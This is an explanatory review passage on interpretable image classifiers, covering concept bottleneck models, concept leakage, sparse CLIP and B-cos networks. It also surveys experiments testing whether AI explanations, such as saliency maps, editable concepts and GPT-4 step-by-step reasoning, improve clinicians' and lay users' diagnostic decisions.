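Adding attribution maps to a network doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the network itself doesn't change, but replacing it with an interpretable one might. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, since the Rashomon set, the set of models with nearly equal accuracy, probably includes an understandable one. She adds that people who understand a model can spot problems in their data and train a better model.

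However, any list of human concepts leaves something out. A birdwatcher may recognise a sparrow by a way of perching that nobody has put into words, and a model that has to answer from 112 named properties cannot use it. An unrestricted network can also compute anything that a concept model computes, so the best possible concept model can at most match the best possible network. This does not refute Rudin, whose claim is about models that people can train on the data they have, but it takes experiments to settle whether that claim is right.

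### Concept models beside ordinary networks

Koh and colleagues reported in 2020 that their concept bottleneck models were competitive with ordinary networks at identifying birds and grading knee X-rays. Results from newer comparisons are less even. Fair comparisons use the same image encoder for both models.

Alshami and colleagues trained six concept models and an ordinary classifier, all built on ResNet-50, on three image collections. Tapli and colleagues instead started from encoders that were already trained, as did Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*. Both groups compared concept models with a linear probe, a single linear layer that classifies images directly from the encoder's output. ImageNet, in the table, is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

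| Images | Encoder | Accuracy without concepts | Accuracy of concept models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 73% | 70–74% | Alshami and colleagues |
| Pascal-Part (objects and their parts) | ResNet-50 | 89% | 52–83% | Alshami and colleagues |
| PartImageNet (objects and their parts) | ResNet-50 | 77% | 9–75% | Alshami and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 100 categories | ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 85.6–90.1% | Tapli and colleagues |
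| ImageNet, 100 categories | Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 93.6–96.1% | Tapli and colleagues |
| ImageNet, all categories | CLIP | 79.7% | 69.8–75.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Birds | CLIP | 81.4% | 75.1–77.7% | Zhang and colleagues |

In six of the seven rows, the best concept model trails by 0.5 to 6 points. On birds with ResNet-50, it is a point ahead. The lowest figures, 9% and 52%, are for models whose concepts can only be yes or no.

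The size of the gap depends a lot on the setup. With the same ResNet-50, the accuracy of Tapli and colleagues' concept model varied by more than 4 points depending on which vision-language model supplied the concept scores. Training the concept model to imitate the probe's logits raised its accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5% in one setting. On photographs of places, a concept model trained the same way reached only 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for the probe.

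In the table, even the weakest concept model built on Perception Encoder, a stronger vision network than ResNet-50, beats the ResNet-50 probe. A developer who upgraded the encoder and added concepts at the same time could therefore misleadingly report that interpretability had improved accuracy.

Poor images can widen the accuracy gap between the probe and the concept models. Zhang and colleagues corrupted photographs with noise, blur, fog and simulated sensor faults. At medium severity on ImageNet, the probe lost 23 points and the concept models lost 22 to 25, so the gap barely changed. On birds, the probe lost 22 points and the concept models lost 27 to 41. At the harshest severity, the top-ranked concept in the explanation also changed for 82% to 91% of ImageNet images on average, but the models still produced explanations as usual.

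Some concepts were much more stable than others. Retraining one bird model's final layer on the most stable quarter of the concepts raised accuracy by 9.5 points on corrupted images and lowered it by half a point on clean ones. Retraining on random quarters of the concepts never helped.

### Designs without a list of concepts

B-cos networks explain their outputs in terms of pixels, so they do not have to describe an image with a short list of words. Böhle and colleagues report that B-cos versions of standard models perform about as well on ImageNet as the originals.

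In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar result with features. A sparse autoencoder doesn't affect a network's accuracy if people use it only to read the network, but if the autoencoder's reconstruction is fed back into the network, the errors add up. In their comparison, one autoencoder lowered a small CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%. They therefore made CLIP itself sparse during training by lengthening the list of numbers that describes each image to 55,296 and passing it through a ReLU so that no number could be negative. After training, fewer than 1% of the numbers are active for a typical image.

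| Task | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Six general collections, including ImageNet | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Six collections of similar categories, such as car models | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| Finding the right caption for a photograph | 62.7% | 59.9% |
| Finding the right photograph for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% |

Small-scale tests suggest why accuracy fell so little. The ReLU alone reduced accuracy only when the list of numbers was too short. Forcing most of the numbers to 0 from the start of training, as autoencoders often do, worked much worse than letting them fall to 0 gradually. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a photograph, which would explain its trouble with captions that mention several things.

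This is good evidence that a model can be sparse without losing much accuracy. It is weaker evidence about interpretability, because the features have no names. The researchers used an ordinary CLIP model to measure how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. The average similarity on ImageNet was 0.55 for the sparse model and 0.52 for the autoencoders, compared with 0.49 for the dataset as a whole.

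### How a concept score can carry the species

A concept model's accuracy supports Rudin's argument only if it comes from the concepts. A concept score can also carry information about the answer that isn't part of the concept's meaning. This is called leakage, and it can make a model look both accurate and interpretable.

Song sparrows and savannah sparrows both have striped chests, so the concept "striped chest" should not help to tell them apart. Suppose that a network gives song sparrows a score of 0.83 for this concept and savannah sparrows a score of 0.79. The final layer can then compute a logit for "song sparrow" as

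z = 200 × (score − 0.81)

This gives 4 for a song sparrow and −4 for a savannah sparrow, or probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. In both cases the explanation shows a striped chest with a score of about 0.8. The reader correctly learns that the chest is striped, but cannot tell that a difference of 0.04 decided the species.

Leakage can also make accurate corrections produce wrong predictions. If a user sees the stripes on a savannah sparrow and raises the stripe score from 0.79 to 1, the logit changes from −4 to 38. The model then classifies the bird as a song sparrow with near certainty.

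Alshami and colleagues measure concept-to-label leakage with a formula from earlier work:

CTL_i = max(0, I(c_i, y) / H(y) − I(c*_i, y) / H(y))

Here y is the class, c_i is the model's score for concept i, and c*_i is the true label for that concept. H(y) is the number of bits needed to identify the class, and I is the number of those bits that the score or the label supplies. If the two sparrows are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The true label is "yes" for both species, so it supplies 0 bits. The score identifies the species, so it supplies 1 bit, and the leakage is 1. If only one of the species had the concept, the true label would also supply 1 bit, and the leakage would be 0 because the concept is supposed to carry that information.

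### What yes-or-no concepts give up

Rounding removes the leak in this example. Both 0.83 and 0.79 become "yes", so the final layer can no longer distinguish the birds. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in models with yes-or-no concepts and more in models with graded ones.

Accuracy dropped most on PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 concepts. Many are as broad as "quadruped head" or "quadruped tail", so two kinds of four-legged animal that show the same parts have identical descriptions. A classifier given the true concepts was right only about 12% of the time. The yes-or-no models reached 9% to 10%, which is close to the most that the concepts allow. The graded models reached 71% to 75%, and most of that accuracy must have come from information other than which parts were present. Both groups predicted the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy, so concept accuracy,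 the usual check on these models, did not reveal the difference.

The loss has causes other than a short list of concepts. Pascal-Part has 89 concepts for 20 classes, yet the yes-or-no models reached only 52% to 70% accuracy on it, compared with 80% to 83% for the graded models. Rounding also discards uncertainty, since 0.55 and 0.99 both become "yes", and Alshami and colleagues note that yes-or-no models are harder to train.

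On birds, the yes-or-no models reached 72% to 73% accuracy, the same as the ordinary network, with almost no leakage. That looks like the result Rudin predicts.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, give reasons to doubt it. CUB is the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. To reduce annotation errors, they took a majority vote within each species and gave every photograph of that species the same 112 labels. A bird whose legs are hidden behind a branch still has a label for leg colour. The labels therefore encode the species, and a network that recognises the species from the head can predict the labels for the rest of the bird.

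The original annotations describe each photograph separately and match the species-wide labels only 82% of the time. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on these per-photograph concepts, the best one identified 37.5% of the birds, far below 73%. The classifiers might do better with more accurate annotations, since a single person annotated each photograph and made mistakes.

The leakage formula cannot detect this problem, because if the true labels already identify the species, a model that works backwards from the species to the labels adds no information beyond them. Rounding the concept scores doesn't solve the problem. In a standard concept model trained on the per-photograph labels, the scores were enough to identify 57% of the birds before rounding and 52% after.

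To find the source of the extra accuracy, the researchers limited how much of the photograph could affect each feature. They trained networks to predict only the concepts, froze the networks, and then fitted a linear classifier to identify the species from the concept scores.

| Area each feature can see | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
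| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the concepts are still fairly accurate, but species accuracy falls close to what the annotations themselves support. Part of the drop reflects lost visual information, since a small patch cannot show the shape of a wing. The networks may also differ in more than their field of view. Training the 33-pixel network on the species as well as the concepts made the concept scores more useful for identifying the species, raising species accuracy to 55%, but less accurate as descriptions of the bird, lowering concept accuracy to 71%.

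Small patches also let researchers see exactly where a score came from. With the species-wide labels, the strongest evidence was near the right part 80% of the time for concepts of the head, but 18% of the time for concepts of the body. The network mostly scored concepts of bodies, wings and tails using patches of the head. With per-photograph labels, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

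### Right answers from wrong concepts

*Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) measures the tradeoff between a model's accuracy and the precision of its concepts. Precision is the share of the concepts a model used for a photograph that a human annotator had also marked. These three models use the same CLIP encoder to identify CUB birds.

| Source of the concept scores | Method of choosing concepts | Species accuracy | Precision |
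|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's match between image and phrase | ℓ0 | 83.2% | 15% |
| Predictor trained on annotations | ℓ0 | 80.0% | 34% |
| Predictor trained on annotations | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 54% |

The annotators judged about six of every seven concepts used by the most accurate model to be wrong. But worse concepts don't by themselves make a model more accurate. Another model that relied on CLIP's matches had a concept precision of 18% and identified only 68.8% of the birds.

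Panousis and Marcos combine accuracy, precision and the share of concepts left unused into a single harmonic mean, also called Clarity. One low component is enough to pull the score down. The model in the last row scores 0.72 and the one in the first row 0.33. The score closely tracked how much 50 people trusted the models after seeing only their concepts, though people can trust a model without being able to tell when it is right.

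A concept model can perform well even with bad concepts because its final layer learns to work with whatever scores it receives. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random mixtures of a network's activations. On a standard set of small photographs, the random mixtures did nearly as well as the same number of meaningful concepts. Tapli and colleagues found much the same with Roman law terms.

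Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested models with a fixed final layer instead of a trained one. Their test images showed simple objects that differed in shape, colour and texture, so they knew the correct rule for getting from concepts to the 36 classes. One model had learned its concepts from abstract patterns that looked unlike the test images. It scored 100% with a trained final layer but only 21% with the correct rule. Another had learned from the labels of an automatic object detector, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 4%, close to the roughly 3% expected from guessing. The detector was built for natural photographs, so this is an extreme case. Random errors did far less harm because they cancel out, unlike consistent errors such as reporting a boat wherever there is water. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the true labels at random, the model still scored 98% with the correct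 rule.

Alshami and colleagues tested whether accurate concept scores came from the right part of the image by measuring how much of the positive attribution for each concept fell inside the part it names. On Pascal-Part, the average was 6% to 7% with Grad-CAM and 5% to 10% with two other attribution methods. The labelled parts cover about 5% of an image on average, so an evenly spread map would have done almost as well. The best-scoring concept model often changed with the attribution method, so the measure is a poor way to choose between models.

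Evidence that doesn't rely on attribution maps supports the same conclusion. Alshami and colleagues tested the bird models on synthetic images with one attribute changed, such as the wing colour. The models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance. The models seem to have memorised which attributes go together in each species.

### When leakage may be worth having

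Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage in a 2026 position paper. As Saralajew and colleagues summarise the argument, a list of concepts is often incomplete, and a model may then need some leakage to be accurate and to respond well to corrections, provided the leakage is "properly localized".

PartImageNet shows the appeal of this. A model that is strictly faithful to its 40 concepts is right about one time in ten, and few people would choose it over one that is right three times in four. The concepts can still be useful if the reader knows how much they leave out. A developer could, for example, send the remaining information through a separate, unnamed channel and display how much it contributes to each prediction. If the concepts added 3.0 to a logit and the unnamed channel added 1.5, the reader would see that a third of the total had no explanation. Tapli and colleagues object that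 such channels undermine the purpose of the model, since part of each prediction no longer rests on anything a person can understand. That is true, but readers can allow for an unexplained share they can see more easily than for the difference between 0.83 and 0.79.

The condition is hard to meet in practice. The concept embedding model, an influential design by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, gives each concept a list of numbers as well as a score. Saralajew and colleagues found that it identified 76.9% of the birds, while a classifier given only the scores identified 69.7%. With per-photograph labels the gap was wider, at 67.5% against 52.2%. The lists evidently contain information about the species that is missing from the scores.

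They also blurred the part of the bird each concept refers to. The concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. A user watching the scores would have seen the prediction change for no apparent reason.

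## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Koh and colleagues showed that correcting one concept can fix a concept model's answer, but they took their corrections from dataset labels. A person might miss the same stripes on a bird that the model missed, or ignore the concept scores. Tests of faithfulness don't measure whether explanations improve people's decisions, so researchers have to show explanations to people and count how often they decide correctly.

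### What a fair test compares

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether boxes around suspicious areas help its doctors read X-rays. It needs one group of doctors who work alone, a second who see the model's diagnosis, and a third who see the diagnosis and the boxes. The effect of the boxes is the difference in performance between the second and third groups. Comparing the third group with the first would measure the combined effect of the diagnosis and the boxes. The first group is still needed to check whether doctors do worse with the model than alone, with or without boxes.

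The test also needs cases that the model gets wrong. In this invented example, the model is right in 80 of 100 cases.

| What doctors see | Correct decisions when the model is right (80 cases) | Correct decisions when the model is wrong (20 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Diagnosis and boxes | 76 | 6 | 82 |

A test that used only the 80 easy cases would report that the boxes raised accuracy from 90% to 95%. In fact they made doctors agree with the model more often whether or not it was right, and the total did not change. In general,

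change in accuracy = r × gain − (1 − r) × loss

where r is the share of cases the model gets right, the gain is the improvement on those cases, and the loss is the decline on the others. Here the gain is 5 percentage points and the loss is 20, which cancel out when r is 0.8. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same boxes would raise accuracy by 3.75 points. With one that is right 60% of the time, they would lower it by 5.

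Many published tests lack one of these parts. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice and acknowledges that wrong advice could impair people's performance. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read each scan without a Grad-CAM map, then with one. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but some of the gain may have come from seeing each scan twice.

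### Trust and satisfaction

Asking doctors whether they like an explanation is easier than measuring their decisions. Ten radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* said explanations made them more willing to adopt a system for judging how far lung cancer had spread. Such ratings may predict whether a hospital will buy a product, but a doctor who trusts a model more will also tend to trust it more when it is wrong.

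Explanations do not reliably increase trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Trust rose in five, did not change significantly in three, and depended on the kind of explanation in two.

In one of the studies in that review, Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians X-rays with correct advice, either with or without annotations on the image. The annotations made emergency and internal medicine doctors more accurate, but had little effect on trust or on the doctors' confidence in their diagnoses. Radiologists did not become significantly more accurate.

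In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of attribution map, Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation, on 166 participants. Participants trusted and were satisfied with all three about equally, but Grad-CAM helped them most in judging what the classifier could do. Guided Backpropagation scored best on mathematical measures of map quality, although its maps of ordinary photographs barely change when researchers scramble a network's weights.

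People can even prefer the more harmful explanation. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to rank four versions of an X-ray assistant. On average, the participants ranked the version with written explanations first and the version with attribution maps last, below the one with no explanation. They also thought the version with maps was 17% less accurate than the version with text, although the two were equally accurate. Yet when the assistant was wrong, they made better decisions with the maps than with the text.

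### Good explanations of wrong answers

Each participant in that experiment read 80 chest X-rays, 20 with each of four versions of the assistant. One version gave only a diagnosis, and the others added a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation or both. The diagnosis was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists also rated the medical correctness of every explanation from 1 to 7, but these ratings don't measure faithfulness.

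Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four versions. Differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated the cases by whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. The table gives one of their examples for each combination.

| Diagnosis | Explanation | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Mostly correct | Pneumonia | People accepted the right answer |
| Right | Mostly incorrect | Aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) | People doubted the right answer |
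| Wrong | Mostly correct | Bleeding in the lungs | People accepted the wrong answer |
| Wrong | Mostly incorrect | Partly collapsed lung | People noticed the mistake |

When good explanations accompanied correct diagnoses and poor ones accompanied wrong diagnoses, people who saw both text and a map were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw only the diagnosis. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the diagnosis, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

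Making explanations describe the X-ray more accurately is therefore not enough to help doctors, because a correct description of cloudy areas in the lung can make a wrong diagnosis more believable. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system would have done well in this experiment because it highlighted punctuation whenever it was wrong, which could have alerted doctors to its errors.

Of the explanations, text alone helped people least in spotting wrong diagnoses. People agreed with the assistant 67.3% of the time when it gave only a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other versions. When the diagnosis was wrong, their accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with text than with a map, and 7.3 points lower than with both. Kayser and colleagues suggest that fluent, assertive language may lead people to trust a system too much. Adding a map to the text seems to have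 counteracted this while adding little time. People took about 43 seconds per X-ray with text, with or without a map, and 36 seconds with no explanation.

The experiment had no unaided group, so it cannot show whether the assistant improved people's decisions in the first place.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Other results for written explanations look much better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Of these three, one group saw a short answer with little or no reasoning, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief comment on each, and the last saw a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

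| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right, of 20 | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 13 (first on the list), 16 (anywhere on it) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 16 | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the radiologists who worked alone, but its 12.2-point lead includes the benefit of the advice itself. The short answer is the closest this experiment comes to advice without an explanation, and the step-by-step group beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

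Better advice may explain part of even that difference. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, which could raise the score of a radiologist who follows its advice by up to 5 percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the step-by-step format still did better. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant effect. Radiologists scored 94.0% on those cases with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer.

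The second check is cleaner but weaker. Its percentages are consistent with a subset of eight cases, and it leaves out the cases in which the format changed GPT-4's answer. It can't rule out a modest benefit from the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. The last column of the table supports this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who read a short answer, though the errors were not all in the same cases. Those who saw the list did badly, perhaps because five named diagnoses look like a complete set and discourage people from considering others.

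GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists. Those who received its advice would have scored higher if they had accepted all of it, including the mistakes.

### Boxes, comparison images and annotated brain scans

A 2024 experiment compared two kinds of visual explanation. The 220 participants were American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, and each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool. The advice was right for six randomly chosen X-rays and wrong for the other two. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the tool's diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

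| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference was statistically significant only for correct advice. The advice itself had a far larger effect than the format. For example, one X-ray showed a dislocation where the collarbone meets the breastbone. Among physicians who received correct advice about it, 160 out of 165 diagnosed it correctly. Only 12 out of 53 diagnosed it correctly when the tool wrongly told them to look for a thickened patch on the lining of the lung.

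Physicians also spent less time on advice that came with boxes, about 19 seconds compared with 23. They moved towards the tool's answer faster with boxes, even when it was wrong. The researchers called this "simple trust" and warned that it could lead to overreliance. The physicians did not rate either format as significantly more useful, so their ratings alone would not have revealed the difference.

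The benefit of boxes over comparison images also depended on the tool's stated confidence, which the researchers set at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, boxes had this benefit for emergency and internal medicine doctors only if the stated confidence was high, and for radiologists only if it was low. This may be because non-specialists were swayed by high-confidence advice that pointed to a specific spot, while radiologists distrusted low-confidence advice that came with only a similar image.

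Every group saw advice with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show that either format is better than advice alone or no advice. It also does not test faithfulness, because radiologists, rather than a network, drew the boxes and chose the comparison images. The results with boxes show what doctors might do with very good explanations. In Jaheen's audit of mammograms, by contrast, the brightest point of a real Grad-CAM map missed the cancer about half the time.

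*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial with a more complete design, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. In 2023, the trial had 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They worked with no AI, with the AI's predictions alone, or with predictions and annotations on the scan. The AI was wrong in 20% of cases.

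The headline result, however, compares correct, annotated advice with no AI. The annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, which would raise the accuracy of a clinician who is right 80% of the time alone to 88%. This improvement combines the benefits of the prediction and the annotations, and it excludes cases where the advice was wrong. Yesil's only direct comparison with plain predictions uses ratings, in which clinicians found the annotated version slightly more useful.

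The trial also found that clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. This result partly depends on how often the AI was right. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, a clinician who rejects 10% of the correct ones makes four errors, while one who accepts 30% of the wrong ones makes three. So each piece of wrong advice can be more likely to cause an error, yet wrong advice can still cause fewer errors in total.

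Random mistakes may be easier to notice than a consistent bias. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) used written cases of hospitalised patients to test whether image explanations would protect clinicians from a biased model. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists this experiment among those in which incorrect advice lowered performance and explanations had no clear effect on performance. Similarly, in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with planted cues, attribution maps did not lead people to reject a faulty model.

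### Concepts that people can change

People could only read the explanations in those experiments. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) let some people edit them. In their bird study, 342 participants sorted photographs of two similar sparrow species with the help of a concept bottleneck model that used six concepts, such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Everyone saw ten photographs, and the model was right about eight of them. The researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible, which avoided a problem Saralajew and colleagues found in the same collection: some labels describe body parts that are hidden in the photograph.

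| Help from the model | Accuracy on all photographs | Accuracy when the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% |
| Species only | 79% | 85% |
| Species and concepts | 82% | 90% |
| Species and editable concepts | 83% | 89% |

Both groups with concepts did significantly better than people without help, but neither did significantly better than people who saw only the species. Accepting every answer from the model would have given 80% accuracy, so people with concepts did only two or three percentage points better than the model. From these figures, accuracy when the model was wrong works out to roughly 70% without help and between 50% and 60% with it, although these differences were not significant.

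Of the 86 participants who could change the concepts, the 56 who did so were 86% accurate, compared with 83% for the whole group. Their accuracy was significantly higher than with only the species shown (p = 0.049). Participants changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right.

This comparison is no longer fully random, though. People who chose to edit were probably more attentive, while the group that saw only the species still included its less attentive members. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, because the same exclusion made no difference in their other experiment, where people sorted real emails from fraudulent ones. But a p-value of 0.049 is barely below the usual 0.05 threshold, and attentiveness may matter more for unfamiliar birds than for emails. A stronger test would require everyone in one group to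 check the concepts.

The email experiment is better evidence that concepts can help people resist a model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who could see its concepts but not edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. Across all the emails, all the groups that had help were about equally accurate.

Editing also seems to have made people less impressed with the model. In the bird study, people who edited concepts gave the model a median rating of 4 for whether it could outperform a novice, while those who saw only the species gave it a 5. A survey of trust alone would have made editable concepts look worse, even though the people who used them made the best decisions.

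### Why two reviews count differently

Two reviews from 2026 seem to reach different conclusions about medical AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 34 of which measured the effect on decisions directly. Jackson and colleagues included 45 studies of AI advice, 13 of which tested whether explanations changed performance.

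| | Ud Din and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Medical imaging | Medicine in general, though mostly imaging |
| Size of studies | Median of 10 clinicians | At least 30 participants |
| Better performance | 23 of 34 | 5 of 13 |
| Mixed results | 6 | Not a separate category |
| No effect | 4 | 6 |
| Worse performance | 1 | 2 |

Much of the difference probably comes from the baseline. Ud Din and colleagues accepted comparisons with no AI as well as with unexplained AI. One of their positive results comes from a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The maps added only 0.8 of the 6 points of improvement, and that gain was not statistically significant. Compared with unexplained AI, then, this study belongs with those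 that found no effect. When surgeons changed a decision after seeing the maps, they changed it to a wrong answer 31% of the time.

The size of the studies also matters. Jackson and colleagues excluded every study with fewer than 30 participants, whereas 33 of the 51 studies in the other review had ten clinicians or fewer. In a small study, an effect usually has to be large to be statistically significant, and researchers may be less inclined to publish a small study that finds no effect. Ud Din and colleagues judged 31 of the studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias, and only eight at low risk.

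Counting results this way also gives every study equal weight and ignores the size of each effect. Six studies without a significant effect do not prove that explanations do nothing, since some may have been too small to detect a useful improvement. Neither review combined the results into one estimate. Ud Din and colleagues considered the studies they reviewed too different for that.

Several of the better studies in their review are less encouraging than the overall result. Among 28 clinicians who diagnosed breast cancer, more detailed explanations led to lower accuracy than the simplest version of the AI's advice. In a hospital emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients with suspected COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

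Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed 86% of the outputs that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment, which they left out of their count because its explanations were designed by hand. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither attribution maps nor maps with added numbers reduced their overreliance on the AI.

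In three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect advice, as in the invented example with the boxes. In others, poor explanations of wrong advice reduced people's trust in it, as they did for some of Kayser and colleagues' X-rays.

Ud Din and colleagues think that examples are more promising than attribution maps. The two studies in which explanations protected clinicians from errors both made people compare alternatives. One gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, which raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both studies are small, and the largest study supporting the preference for examples measured understanding, trust and satisfaction among 118 non-experts.

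The experiment with 220 physicians seems to contradict them, since physicians did worse with comparison images than with boxes when the advice was right. But those images always supported the tool's diagnosis. When the tool wrongly suggested pneumonia, the physician saw a typical case of pneumonia and never one of the disease the patient actually had.
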